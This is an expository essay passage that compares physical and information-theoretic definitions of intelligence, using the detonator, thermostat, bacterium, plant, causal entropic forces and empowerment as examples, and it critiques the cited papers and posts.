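The switch scores high on lift partly because the calculation credits it with work that people did earlier. We can split the 45 bits by imagining that the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to press, which gives the explosion a probability of 0.5. Connecting the switch to the TNT has already raised the probability from 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.5. That accounts for 44 bits, which belong to the people who designed and wired the detonator. The operator's decision adds the remaining bit.

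Other people may have made further selections. If the planners had to choose one of the 510 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface, they made a selection of about 29 bits, which came from neither the switch nor the person who pressed it. Others chose a substance stable enough to store and energetic enough to be useful. Their choice made every later explosion possible, but they didn't have to be present when someone pressed the switch.

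But if credit always passes back to designers, the mathematician may not keep much either. Her teachers chose what to teach her, and earlier mathematicians invented her notation and proved the results she relies on. Ashby considers the same objection to machines, that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He answers that designers can select the thing that does the selecting. For example, a gardener makes one choice when he picks a sieve with a certain mesh, and the sieve then sorts all the soil without him having to inspect each stone.

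Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, shows how a machine might deserve some credit for selection. It had four connected units, each with a needle, and it was at rest only when all four needles were stable at their central positions. If they weren't, the machine changed its internal connections and tried again. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, but he didn't work out which ones would succeed. If only one of them would restore stability in a given situation, the machine, rather than Ashby, made an 18-bit selection by finding it.

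Ashby develops this point in another paper in the same collection, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he argues that a machine can show more design than its designer put in if it can use information from its own experience. Its real designer is then both the person who built it and the environment that supplied the information.

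This suggests a fairer rule, which gives a system credit for the selections it makes using information its designers didn't have. The switch gets no credit, because its designers knew what pressing it would do. The Homeostat gets credit for up to 18 bits. The mathematician gets credit for every wrong turning she recognised that her teachers couldn't have foreseen, though these would be hard to count. A sieve is a problem for the rule, because the gardener doesn't know which stones are in the soil. We would have to say either that a sieve is very slightly intelligent or that sorting by a fixed rule isn't enough.

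The introduction also says that a highly intelligent device uses information efficiently to make a high degree of appropriate selection. Both the efficiency and the high degree of selection are necessary. The switch does not make a high degree of selection, but it would get a perfect score on efficiency alone, because it turns one bit of instruction into one bit of outcome without error. The Szilard engine with the faulty instrument had a perfect score for a similar reason.

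### Why energy may still matter

Counting selection handles the detonator by ignoring energy, but the LessWrong post *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* gives a reason to include it. An agent that tried to model all the information it receives would have far too much to process, most of it irrelevant.

The post gives the example of moving cubes. A few numbers can describe each cube's position and motion. A video of the cubes also contains scratches, reflections and changes in the light, which may take many more bits to describe. But a scratch displaces only a tiny part of a cube's mass, and the light carries little energy. An agent that tracked energy would focus on the cubes' motion, which is what it needs to know if one is about to fall on it. The post concludes that a good model should correlate with a system's energy, at least more than it captures the information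 in observations of the system.

The detonator partly supports this view. In terms of optimisation power, choosing whether to detonate a kiloton of TNT counts the same as choosing heads or tails, because each choice is one bit. Energy can indicate which choices have large physical consequences.

The amount of energy involved is a less reliable guide to which events deserve attention beforehand. Pressing the button takes 6 millijoules, less than a coin releases when it falls from a table. An observer who tracked only the large flows of energy in the room would ignore the operator's finger until the explosion. To see why her finger matters, the observer has to know what the wire is connected to. The same kind of information about causes would show why a signature on a contract matters, however little ink it takes.

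A commenter on the post objected that agents care about free energy, not energy as such. The post's author agreed that free energy is especially important, but replied that most people can easily get it from a power outlet or a snack cabinet. This is another reason energy can't distinguish the mathematician from her colleague, since both have enough of it.

The author is also unsure whether energy should always be literal, and allows for metaphorical kinds such as "vitality". A metaphorical energy could cover contracts and proofs as well as falling cubes, but vitality, unlike literal energy, has no unit of measurement.

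## The thermostat, the bacterium and the plant: how much control counts as intelligence

A thermostat keeps measuring the temperature and acts on each reading, unlike a detonator, which acts once and can't respond to anything afterwards. This makes the thermostat about the simplest device with feedback, and the LessWrong contributor credits it with a tiny amount of intelligence. If intelligence is the quality of control over energy, we should be able to say what a thermostat lacks that a bacterium or a plant has.

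### What a thermostat does well

Suppose a house loses 250 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and warming it by one degree takes 10 million joules. The owner sets the thermostat to 20°C. Once a minute, it reads the temperature and turns a 10-kilowatt boiler on if the house is below 20°C and off if it isn't. Each reading determines only whether the boiler is on or off, so it is worth at most one bit, and that bit directs up to 600,000 joules.

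When it is 0°C outside, the house loses 5,000 watts. With the boiler on, it gains 5,000 watts more than it loses and warms by 0.03 degrees a minute. With the boiler off, it cools at the same rate. If heat spreads through the house quickly, the temperature stays within about 0.03 degrees of the target. (Real thermostats allow a wider swing, because switching a boiler every minute would wear it out.)

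A timer that ran the boiler for half of every hour would do almost as well that day. But if the temperature outside fell to −10°C, the timer would still supply 5,000 watts on average, and the house would settle at 10°C. The thermostat would run the boiler three quarters of the time and keep the house at 20°C. The thermostat does better than the timer only because the weather varies.

A steady temperature doesn't prove that anything is controlling it. A deep cellar stays at nearly the same temperature all year without a sensor, because the ground around it warms and cools so slowly. In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a way to separate what feedback contributes from what would happen without it. They proved that

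Δ*H*(with feedback) ≤ Δ*H*(without feedback) + *I*,

where Δ*H*(with feedback) is the number of bits by which a controller reduces the uncertainty about a system's state, Δ*H*(without feedback) is the largest reduction possible without measuring anything, and *I* is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's action.

For example, suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails, and someone who wants heads may either turn it over or leave it. If she can't look, the coin is still equally likely to show either side whatever she does, so she removes no uncertainty. If she looks first, she can always get heads, which removes one bit. If she misreads the coin one time in ten, it ends up heads 90 per cent of the time, and she removes 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information she got by looking. But if the rules let her replace the coin with one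 that shows heads, she can remove the whole bit without looking, so, as with the cellar, the perfect result doesn't depend on information.

The bound resembles Sagawa and Ueda's limit on work, but it applies to uncertainty rather than energy. It also shows how a thermostat can manage with one bit at a time. One bit can't remove much uncertainty, but the thermostat gets another a minute later, and the weather takes hours to change.

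### Where it fails

Poth and colleagues divide accuracy into trueness (how close the average result is to the target) and precision (how close the results are to each other). If a lamp beside the thermostat warms its sensor by 5 degrees, the house will stay within 0.03 degrees of 15°C, which is 5 degrees below the target. The thermostat is as precise as before, but it has lost its trueness and cannot detect the error. A person in the house would put on a jumper, notice the lamp and move it.

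The thermostat also meets only one kind of disturbance. In a heatwave it turns the boiler off, and then it has nothing left to do. If someone leaves a window open in January, it heats the garden. Ashby stated the general principle, his law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If each disturbance would lead to a different outcome under any one response, then, counting in bits,

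variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Suppose a greenhouse can be too hot or too cold, too damp or too dry, and too bright or too dark. That makes eight kinds of disturbance, or 3 bits. A heater that is either on or off has two responses, or 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain and the plants will experience at least four different conditions. If the gardener adds a mister and a blind, each with two settings, there are eight responses, which makes it possible to give the plants the same conditions every time. But a controller that worked the blind at random would still have eight responses and would not keep the conditions the same. A controller needs enough information to choose between its responses, as well as enough responses to satisfy Ashby's law.

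Poth and colleagues point out that a mammal's body has the same parts as a thermostat: sensors, something that compares the reading with a target, and something that acts on the difference. But a mammal has many more ways to control its temperature. It can send more or less blood to its skin, shiver, sweat, or walk into the shade, so it can cope with a heatwave as well as a frost.

Adaptation is separate from both accuracy and the range of disturbances a system can handle. A basic thermostat follows the same rule in its twentieth winter as in its first. Some newer models record how long a house takes to warm up and start the boiler earlier if the house warms slowly. They respond to the same disturbance with the same boiler as a basic thermostat, but they change their rule based on those records.

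### A bacterium that climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a random new direction, and swims again. It senses chemicals such as the amino acid aspartate. If the concentration is rising, it tends to swim longer before the next tumble, so it gradually moves towards the source.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information the cells get as they navigate a chemical gradient. They tracked swimming cells to find out what changes in concentration a cell would encounter. They stuck other cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration around them by 10 per cent, and used fluorescence to follow the activity of the enzymes that pass the signal on. By comparing the response with the random noise in the same enzymes, they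 calculated that a cell gets only about 0.01 bits a second in a shallow gradient, where the concentration changes over millimetres or centimetres.

A bacterium gets 0.01 bits of information a second, or one bit every 100 seconds. It would need about one bit a second to detect, before each tumble, whether it was heading up or down the gradient. It therefore turns with only a very slight bias in the right direction, but a cell that swims at 23 micrometres a second still climbs the gradient at about 0.9 micrometres a second. At that speed it gains a millimetre in 18 minutes, using 11 bits of information.

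Mattingly and colleagues also derived the maximum speed at which any cell swimming this way could climb a gradient for a given rate of information. This maximum rises with the square root of the information rate, so doubling it takes four times the rate. The cells reached 66 per cent of the maximum speed, give or take 5 percentage points.

The bacteria collect information far less well than they use it. In a follow-up, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a perfect sensor could learn from the molecules that reach the cell. In shallow gradients the cells captured little more than 1 per cent of this at best, because their own signalling is noisy. This is the same gap as in the Szilard engine, where an operator with a faulty instrument got a perfect score for using what little she knew. A single figure for the quality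 of the bacterium's control would have to combine 66 per cent for using information with 1 per cent for collecting it, and neither measurement provides a rule for doing so.

The sensor may be poor because a better one would use more energy than the improvement would justify. The cell already uses energy continuously to keep its sensor adjusted. When the aspartate concentration rises, the enzymes' activity drops and then recovers over about ten seconds, so the cell can detect the next small change at both low and high concentrations. In the simplest feedback network that can make this adjustment, the power required rises in proportion to the speed of the adjustment and to the logarithm of its accuracy. At a given speed, cutting the error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes as much extra power as cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

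A cell uses most of its sensing energy to keep the sensing system ready. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* estimates that responding to a sudden change in concentration takes about 10 per cent as much energy as keeping the system running over the same period. The response gives the cell less than one bit of information.

The obvious measures don't explain why a bacterium should rank above a thermostat. A thermostat that takes one reading a minute gets up to 0.017 bits a second, slightly more than the bacterium gets in a shallow gradient. Each has two responses, since the thermostat switches on or off and the bacterium swims or tumbles. A growing *E. coli* runs on roughly half a trillionth of a watt, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for each bit it acquires, while each of the thermostat's bits directs about 10¹⁶ times as much energy. If we judged control by the energy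 each bit directs, the thermostat would rank far above the bacterium, as the detonator ranked above the mathematician.

The bacterium is ahead in other ways. It adjusts its own sensor, it can detect sugars and several amino acids, and its swimming usually brings it food, whereas people have to supply the boiler's gas. But its rule is as fixed as the thermostat's. In the 2021 experiments, *E. coli* cells kept swimming towards a chemical relative of aspartate that they can't digest.

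### A plant that rations its starch

Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that biologists use in the laboratory, is a good test for the control definition because it controls its own store of energy. It makes starch by day and lives on it at night. If it uses the starch too fast, it starves before dawn, and if it uses it too slowly, it misses a chance to grow. By dawn it has normally used about 95 per cent of the starch.

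In 2010 Alexander Graf, Alison Smith and colleagues reported an experiment on plants used to 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness. When the lights went out after only 8 hours, the plants immediately burned their starch more slowly, so it still lasted until the usual dawn. Suppose a plant makes 5 units of starch per hour of light. After a normal day it has 60 units for 12 hours of darkness, so it should use 5 an hour. After 8 hours of light it has 40 units for 16 hours of darkness, so it should use 2.5 an hour. At 5 units an hour, it would run out halfway through the night.

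The plant behaves as if it had divided the amount of starch by the time left until dawn. In 2013 Smith, the physicist Martin Howard and their colleagues proposed that it does this with two kinds of molecule, one whose quantity tracks the starch and another whose quantity tracks the time left.

The calculation depends on an internal clock that places the next dawn 24 hours after the last one. Graf and colleagues also grew plants under artificial 28-hour days. These plants ran out of starch about 24 hours after the last dawn, several hours before the lights came on.

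A plant weighing half a gram might hold 5 milligrams of starch, which stores about 85 joules. Spread over 12 hours, that is 2 milliwatts. The boiler delivers 85 joules in a hundredth of a second. Yet the plant's control looks better than the thermostat's, because it takes into account how much energy the plant has and how long that energy will have to last.

| System | Information acquired | How well it does | What defeats it |
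|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | up to 0.017 bits a second | within 0.03 degrees of the target | a heatwave, or a lamp beside the sensor |
| *E. coli* | about 0.01 bits a second | 66 per cent of the fastest climb its information allows | an attractant it can't digest |
| Thale cress | no comparable figure | uses about 95 per cent of its starch by dawn | a 28-hour day |

Each system has an exact measure of success, but we can't compare 0.03 degrees with 95 per cent of a store of starch.

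### The scale from a rock to a civilisation

The LessWrong contributor nevertheless ranks such systems, from a rock, which has essentially no intelligence, through fire, thermostats, plants, bacteria, insects, mammals and humans to civilisations. Only some of these steps follow from the definition.

A thermostat belongs above a rock and a fire because only the thermostat has feedback. The definition should give rock and fire zero, since neither uses information to direct energy towards a goal. The contributor puts fire slightly above rock because fire responds to its surroundings, but half admits the problem by calling what fire has "pre-intelligence".

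A plant ranks above a thermostat because it meets more of the definition's conditions. It captures, stores and allocates energy, and it maintains itself. This ranking holds only because the definition does not require accuracy, at which the thermostat is excellent.

The contributor gives no reason to put bacteria after plants. A bacterium reacts in a second or less, while a plant adjusts more things more slowly. The definition gives no way to weigh speed against breadth, so it is equally consistent with the opposite order.

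On average, mammals can learn and plan better than insects, and humans better than other mammals. Poth and colleagues describe how a rat in a Y-shaped maze first explores both arms on foot, but later pauses at the fork while cells in its brain fire as if it were running down one arm and then the other. Trying the options in its head saves energy. They also describe New Caledonian crows that bent a piece of wire into a hook to reach food when no ready-made tool was available. A rule that works only in one setting would not produce that hook. But crows are neither insects nor mammals, and few mammals could do the same, so ranking whole classes of animal gives only a rough summary.

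The last step, from a human to a civilisation, is partly justified, because civilisations can plan for longer and cope with disasters that would kill someone living alone. But the contributor also mentions the enormous scale on which civilisations direct energy, which shouldn't count under a definition that excludes the quantity of energy.

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, arranges systems differently. He treats intelligence as a property of all systems, and says that purely physical ones have a bare minimum of it when they become more ordered. Above them he places artificial systems, then living things, then humans. The contributor's scale gives AI systems no fixed place, because they can be very capable but depend on people to keep them running. Hochberg says his order doesn't mean that some systems perform better than others, since each is suited to its own conditions and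 goals. The contributor also concedes that intelligence has many dimensions. Without a rule for weighing these dimensions, we can rank one system above another only if that system does at least as well on all of them, and by that test we can't rank the bacterium above the thermostat.

### Information that keeps a system going

Perhaps a thermostat's accuracy counts for little because its information doesn't benefit the thermostat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) make this idea precise in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. Any two things that affect each other share some information, meaning that we can learn something about the state of one from the state of the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the part that a system needs to continue existing its semantic information.

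To test whether a system's survival depends on its connection to its surroundings, we can scramble that connection and see whether the system survives as well as before. The test measures survival by how narrow a range of states the system is likely to be in. A living bird's temperature and chemistry stay within tight limits, while a dead bird can decay into any of a vast number of arrangements.

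They give three examples. Rocks swapped between fields will be no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be much the same an hour later, even though it needs a constant flow of energy. But a bird moved to a different forest after hiding its winter food will probably starve, because it depended on the information in its memory to stay alive.

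Suppose the bird hid its food in one of 1,024 hollow trees and uses 10 bits of memory to record which one. It also remembers 30 bits about where last month's puddles were. Scrambling the puddle information would not affect its survival, so only the 10 bits about food are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of semantic to total information, here 25 per cent, the semantic efficiency. Useless memory also sets a minimum on dissipation, as the one-molecule engine showed. Information can even have negative value. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better if it sensed nothing.

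This test shows what the thermostat lacks. If we scramble its readings, the house gets uncomfortable, but the thermostat lasts just as long. The test also excludes the hurricane without relying on what people ordinarily call intelligent. However, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the whole house, wrong readings in January could burst the pipes, and the same bits become semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the boundary, the timescale and the measure of survival to the researcher, though they suggest that one might choose the boundary and timescale that maximize semantic information.

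The test doesn't work as a measure of intelligence, and they don't offer it as one. If we scrambled everything the mathematician knows about prime numbers, she would be just as likely to be alive next year, unless she lost her job and couldn't find another. So under the test, nearly all the information that makes her good at mathematics would count as meaningless. The honeybee that dies defending its hive is also a problem for the test, unless we treat the hive as the system.

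### Useful structure

*Intelligence as Useful Structure*, a 2026 preprint by Boris Djordjevic, the founder of a company that develops AI infrastructure tools, broadens the test to allow goals other than survival. It counts the bits that a system's internal state carries about whatever matters for its goal, beyond what its past observations already reveal. The efficiency with which a system learns is then

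efficiency = Δ*C* / *W*,

where Δ*C* is the gain in useful bits and *W* is the work dissipated in gaining them. A trained system that has stopped learning gains nothing, so the preprint doesn't treat efficiency as the whole of intelligence. It also reports how many useful bits the system has and how often it succeeds across a range of environments, which it calls adaptive reach.

The preprint illustrates this with three simple agents. In each of eight rounds, each agent sees two random bits. One bit determines which of two actions is right, and the other is irrelevant. One agent stores only the relevant bit, another stores both, and the third stores only the irrelevant one.

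| What the agent stores | Bits stored | Useful bits | Work dissipated, in units of *kT* ln 2 | Useful bits per unit | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant bit | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

Both agents that store the relevant bit choose correctly every time in training, so a test score wouldn't distinguish them. But the one that also stores the irrelevant bit, which would rank first if we counted stored bits, does much worse across 1,000 new environments with one to four irrelevant features.

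This is a sensible distinction, but the evidence for it is slight. The preprint has a single author and uses a toy example. Instead of measuring energy use, it assumes that the agent with the larger memory erases three bits a round and the others two, each at Landauer's minimum. The 50 per cent advantage in efficiency follows directly from that assumption. To its credit, the preprint also says what would count against it, such as finding that a system's size predicts its success in new environments better than its useful bits do.

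The example also shows that the number of useful bits depends on the goal. If the other bit had determined the right action, the agent in the last row would have one useful bit and the agent in the first row would have none, even though each would have stored the same bits and dissipated the same 16 units of work as before.

### Where the goal comes from

Judging how well a system controls energy requires a standard, and in each of these cases the standard comes from outside physics. The thermostat's owner chose 20°C. Mattingly and colleagues judged their bacteria by how fast they climbed a chemical gradient, even though it led to nothing they could eat. We judge the plant by whether its starch lasts until dawn because we assume it is better for a plant not to starve.

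Survival looks like the most natural standard because it doesn't depend on an observer's wishes. For this reason, Kolchinsky and Wolpert prefer it to goals that a scientist assigns. They also reject a standard based on evolution, under which a black spot in a frog's vision means a fly because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors eat. That standard would apply only to things with the right evolutionary history, and they want a theory that also covers newly designed organisms and objects that never evolved.

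But nothing in physics makes survival a better outcome than any other. The same equations describe living and dead birds equally well. Survival alone would also give the wrong ranking, since a rock outlasts every bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid that result by asking how much a system's survival depends on information. That is a reasonable question, but they chose it because they were interested in systems that act to keep themselves going.

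*Intelligence as Useful Structure* accepts that its goal is not derived from physics and replies, correctly, that behavioural definitions have the same problem. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but someone has to choose the goals and environments. An IQ test likewise depends on what its designers thought worth testing. Rejecting the control definition because it needs a goal would mean rejecting nearly every other definition too.

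The reply shows that the control definition is no worse off than its rivals, but not that energy makes it better. We can compare the power use of a bacterium and a government without deciding what either is for. Judging control requires a goal, though, and once we specify one, we can measure success in degrees, micrometres or the hours that a plant's starch lasts. We need joules only when the goal concerns energy or when we want to know how much energy success took.

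## The balanced pole: is keeping options open a mark of intelligence?

Defining intelligence by how well a system controls energy requires a goal, and physics doesn't supply one. Counting the system's options seems to avoid this problem. A system that can still do many different things is more likely to get whatever it later needs, so having more options helps with almost any goal. If keeping options open were the mark of intelligence, nobody would have to decide what the system is for.

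The control definition already has a clause about future options. The LessWrong post *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information* supports this clause with examples of systems that succeed for a while by using up their options. A trader makes money by taking on hidden risks, a parasite reproduces by killing its host, and a government raises output by running down the country's capital.

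In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross argues that intelligence is a process that tries to maximise future freedom of action, and that upright walking, tool use and cooperation are side effects of this process.

### A force towards more possible futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more ways to be crumpled than to be straight. Physicists call this an entropic force, because it pushes a system towards conditions that can come about in more ways. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replace the arrangements a system could have now with the paths it could follow between now and some later time, the horizon. The path entropy is

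*S* = −*k* Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each path, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the sum covers all possible paths. (For continuous motion, the sum becomes an integral.) It is high when there are many paths and none is much likelier than the rest. The force is

*F* = *T*(path) ∇*S*,

where ∇*S* is how steeply the path entropy rises as the starting position changes, and *T*(path) is a number that sets the strength of the force.

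Suppose a particle moves at random along a row of seven cells, one step left or right each second. From an end cell, it can only step inwards. From the middle cell there are eight equally likely paths over the next three seconds, so the path entropy is 3 bits. From an end cell there are only three paths, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle.

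Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force disappears: when all positions are equivalent, when the horizon shrinks to zero, and when neither the system nor its surroundings behave randomly.

### What the simulations showed

Wissner-Gross and Freer tried the force in four simulations. In the simplest, it pushed a particle to the centre of a box, the point farthest from the walls. In another, it acted on a cart with a pole hanging from it, but not on the pole itself. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. They explain that an upright pole needs little energy to reach any other angle, whereas a hanging pole has to be lifted. Spinning the pole continuously would also take it through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its possible motions would be less varied.

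The other two simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In one, a large disc stood for an animal, and a small disc lay in a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which drove the first one out. In the other, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle attached to a shared string. Pulling together moved a third disc much more strongly than pulling separately, but the two started in different positions, so they had to time their pulls. Although the force acted on each disc independently, they lined up, pulled together and brought the third disc within reach.

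It is impressive that one rule handled all four. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes Wissner-Gross as saying that, unlike nearly all other AI, the software needs no explicit goal. But he and Freer did choose a goal, maximising path entropy, and tested it on puzzles where success increases the variety of possible paths. In a LessWrong thread about the paper, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a commenter objected that one could run such a simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then call them a hand, a tool and a piece of food.

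The rule would fail on some tasks, such as pushing a cork into a bottle or shutting a dog in a kennel. Success leaves the cork or the dog with fewer places to go, so the force would tend to push the other way. A person can free the dog or shut it in, depending on the goal.

### Objections to the force

In *Comment*, the physicist Kappen (2013) argues that the formula doesn't produce the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe. In their simulations, the random knocks are equally strong everywhere. If time advances in steps, each step then adds the same amount to the path entropy wherever the system is, so the path entropy is the same from every starting position and the force is zero.

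The result for the row of cells depends on how the walls behave. In the version above, a particle in an end cell has only one possible move, but Wissner-Gross and Freer's walls are elastic, so particles bounce off them. Suppose a knock towards the wall sends a particle in an end cell back into the same cell, and a knock the other way moves it inwards. Every step then has two equally likely results, whichever cell the particle is in. Every cell has eight equally likely paths from it and a path entropy of 3 bits, so nothing pushes the particle towards the middle.

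Kappen allows for exceptions. Walls that absorbed particles would make the path entropy vary, but then the walls would cause the behaviour. If the calculation left out some moving parts, his proof would not apply, which might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles but not the box or the pole. In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite and has to be measured relative to a reference motion, which the paper doesn't specify. If he is right, the cart balanced its pole because of something in the software that the published formula leaves out.

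The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader criticism in the *New Yorker*, calling the physics "made up" because real particles don't obviously behave like this (reported in Ball, 2013, *Stuck in the middle again*). Ball, a science writer, replies that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under a different law. Davis answered that physicists may value a simple equation that yields roughly intelligent behaviour, but psychologists and AI researchers care more about how much a theory explains or can do. Both points are reasonable, but Ball's defence only gives us a reason to explore the force, not to think that intelligence works this way.

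No known physical force depends on the paths a system might take later. A rubber band, for example, responds to the arrangements its molecules can have now. Ball (2013) notes that the simulated particles had no real reason to obey the force, because the researchers "just imposed" it. Inside Science reports that they also gave the software a model of each situation. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) points out that the simulated agents therefore get a glimpse of the future that living things generally don't. Wissner-Gross told the magazine that he was looking for a biologically plausible mechanism.

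The 2013 paper suggests how a real agent might do without a special force. It could learn a model of its world, use the model to sample possible futures, and move towards whatever keeps more of them open. Natural selection might favour agents that do this, because they would cope better with change. This is a good reply, but it replaces the force with a strategy, and to use that strategy the agent would have to learn how carts and poles behave. That learning is the "prediction" half of Yudkowsky and Soares's account of intelligence, and the simulations leave it out.

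The simulations also supply the cart's energy. Wissner-Gross and Freer got interesting behaviour only when *kT*(path) was greater than the energy the task required, such as lifting the pole. Lifting a real 100-gram pole one metre long from hanging to upright takes about 1 joule, so *T*(path) would have to be more than 7 × 10²² kelvin. The centre of the Sun is at about 15 million kelvin. This "temperature" sets how hard the cart pushes, and the formula does not count the energy spent pushing.

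*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as a claim about what an observer knows. An observer who doesn't know where an animal is heading can treat all its possible destinations as equally likely. If the left fork of a path leads to one destination and the right fork to three, the observer should expect the animal to turn right three times in four. This may help to predict how a group of animals moves, but it doesn't measure intelligence, because an animal that picked its destination at random, with equal odds for each, would fit the prediction perfectly.

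### Empowerment

Empowerment measures options without assuming any new force. According to Takahashi and Hayashi, Klyubin and colleagues introduced it as a general-purpose goal, on the idea that organisms tend to seek situations where they have more influence. It is the largest number of bits that an agent's actions can transmit to its own later observations:

empowerment = max *I*(actions; later observation),

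where *I* is the mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In three moves it can reach 25 cells: its own, 4 at a distance of one, 8 at two and 12 at three. It has 125 possible sequences of moves, but many end in the same cell. If it chooses sequences so that it is equally likely to end in each cell, it transmits log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. At the closed end of a corridor one cell wide, the same 125 sequences lead to only 4 cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits. An agent that chose its moves to increase its empowerment would leave the corridor.

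Empowerment depends on what the agent can observe. If the agent can sense only its east-west position, it can tell apart 7 columns on the open grid and its empowerment falls to 2.8 bits. If it can't tell any cells apart, its empowerment is zero, however freely it moves.

In the LessWrong thread, a commenter who worked with Daniel Polani, one of the researchers behind empowerment, called it "essentially identical" to Wissner-Gross and Freer's idea. The two are closely related, but randomness adds to path entropy and reduces empowerment. A leaf in a storm has high path entropy because it has many possible paths, but it has no empowerment because it can't choose between them. On the grid, where every move does what the agent intends, the causal entropic force is zero and empowerment is at its highest. If the agent had only two actions and each produced the other's result one time in ten, its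 empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.53, the same amount of information that Szilard's operator gets from her faulty instrument.

Empowerment fits the word "option" better, because an option is something one can choose. But it doesn't measure how much the options matter. A television remote with 1,000 channels gives its user about 10 bits of empowerment within a few button presses, while a surgeon who can either operate or not has only one bit.

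### Empowerment per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi define empowerment per joule as the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observation, divided by the average energy the actions use, with the actions chosen to make this ratio as large as possible.

The ratio breaks down if one of the actions uses no energy, because the highest scores then go to an agent that almost never does anything else. Suppose an agent can either wait, which uses no energy, or take a step, which uses 1 joule. If it steps half the time, each turn transmits 1 bit and uses half a joule on average, which gives 2 bits per joule. If it steps only one turn in 100, each turn transmits 0.08 bits but uses just 0.01 joules on average, which gives 8 bits per joule. At one turn in a million the ratio is 21, and it keeps rising without limit as steps get rarer.

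Takahashi and Hayashi also warn that if waiting uses no energy, the agent can look as if it is transmitting information when its surroundings are changing by themselves. One of their remedies is to count the energy the agent uses while idle. If the agent uses 1 joule per turn to exist and 1 more to take a step, it can transmit at most 0.69 bits per joule, which it reaches by stepping on 38 per cent of turns. They prefer to report how much empowerment an agent can get from each energy budget, rather than rely on a single ratio.

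Even a corrected ratio doesn't measure intelligence. Takahashi and Hayashi say that empowerment describes what a body can do in a given situation and isn't meant to score the controller, which may use far less than that capacity. In chess, White has 20 legal opening moves, so a grandmaster and a beginner both start with 4.3 bits of empowerment. The agent on the grid also keeps its 4.6 bits even if it never moves.

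We could score the controller by how much it changes its own empowerment compared with doing nothing. An agent that walks out of the corridor to open ground gains 2.6 bits. This score would make the options clause exact enough to rank real systems, at least where we can list their actions and observations. It would also rank a player who keeps her pieces mobile above one who gives up a piece to win.

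### Options given up for a goal

Fire is weaker evidence for the clause than it seems, because the definition already excludes fire for not using information. To test the clause, we need systems that differ mainly in how they treat their options.

Suppose two traders know the odds equally well. The cautious one earns 0.5 per cent a month without risk, while the reckless one earns 2 per cent a month but has a 1 per cent chance each month of losing everything. After ten years the cautious trader has 1.8 times the original sum, while the reckless one has a 30 per cent chance of having 10.8 times as much and a 70 per cent chance of having nothing. The reckless trader's average result is 3.2 times the original sum.

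Which trader makes the better decision depends on the goal. Most people would call the cautious trader wiser, particularly if the money is someone's pension. But if a client needs ten times her money within ten years for something essential, the cautious trader is certain to fail her, while the reckless one has a 30 per cent chance of success. The options clause ranks the cautious trader higher in both cases. The LessWrong contributor's trader may seem unintelligent because the risk he takes on is *hidden*. If he doesn't know about the 1 per cent, he has made a bad prediction, which a definition based on using information already counts against him.

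The parasite isn't a clear case either, because killing the host is a mistake only for a parasite that still needs it. The larvae of parasitoid wasps normally kill the caterpillars they feed on, and there are tens of thousands of species of these wasps.

Chess provides a sharper counterexample. In the smothered mate, a player moves her queen next to the enemy king, where a rook has to capture it. The rook then blocks the king's last way out, and a knight gives checkmate. The player gives up a piece that can have as many as 27 moves, and checkmate ends the game, leaving her with none. A program that only maximised its future moves would avoid winning for as long as it could.

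The clause no longer excludes anything if it counts every option that might come later. A defender could say that winning gets the player into better tournaments, and perhaps it does, but she would have played just as well if this game had been her last. Almost any success opens up some later option, and so do many failures. A bankrupt trader, for example, can write a book about the bankruptcy.

Suppose a mathematician spends thirty years on one theorem and proves it on the day she dies. She has given up every other problem and every other career, and has no options left at the end. Her proof may give other mathematicians new options, but proving it would be no less intelligent if nobody ever used the result. A honeybee that dies defending its hive also gives up all its options.

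The opposite extreme is the particle in the box. It hovers at the centre, where it has the widest choice of paths, without using any of them. A squirrel that behaved like this would store nuts all winter and starve, because eating a nut removes the option of eating it later.

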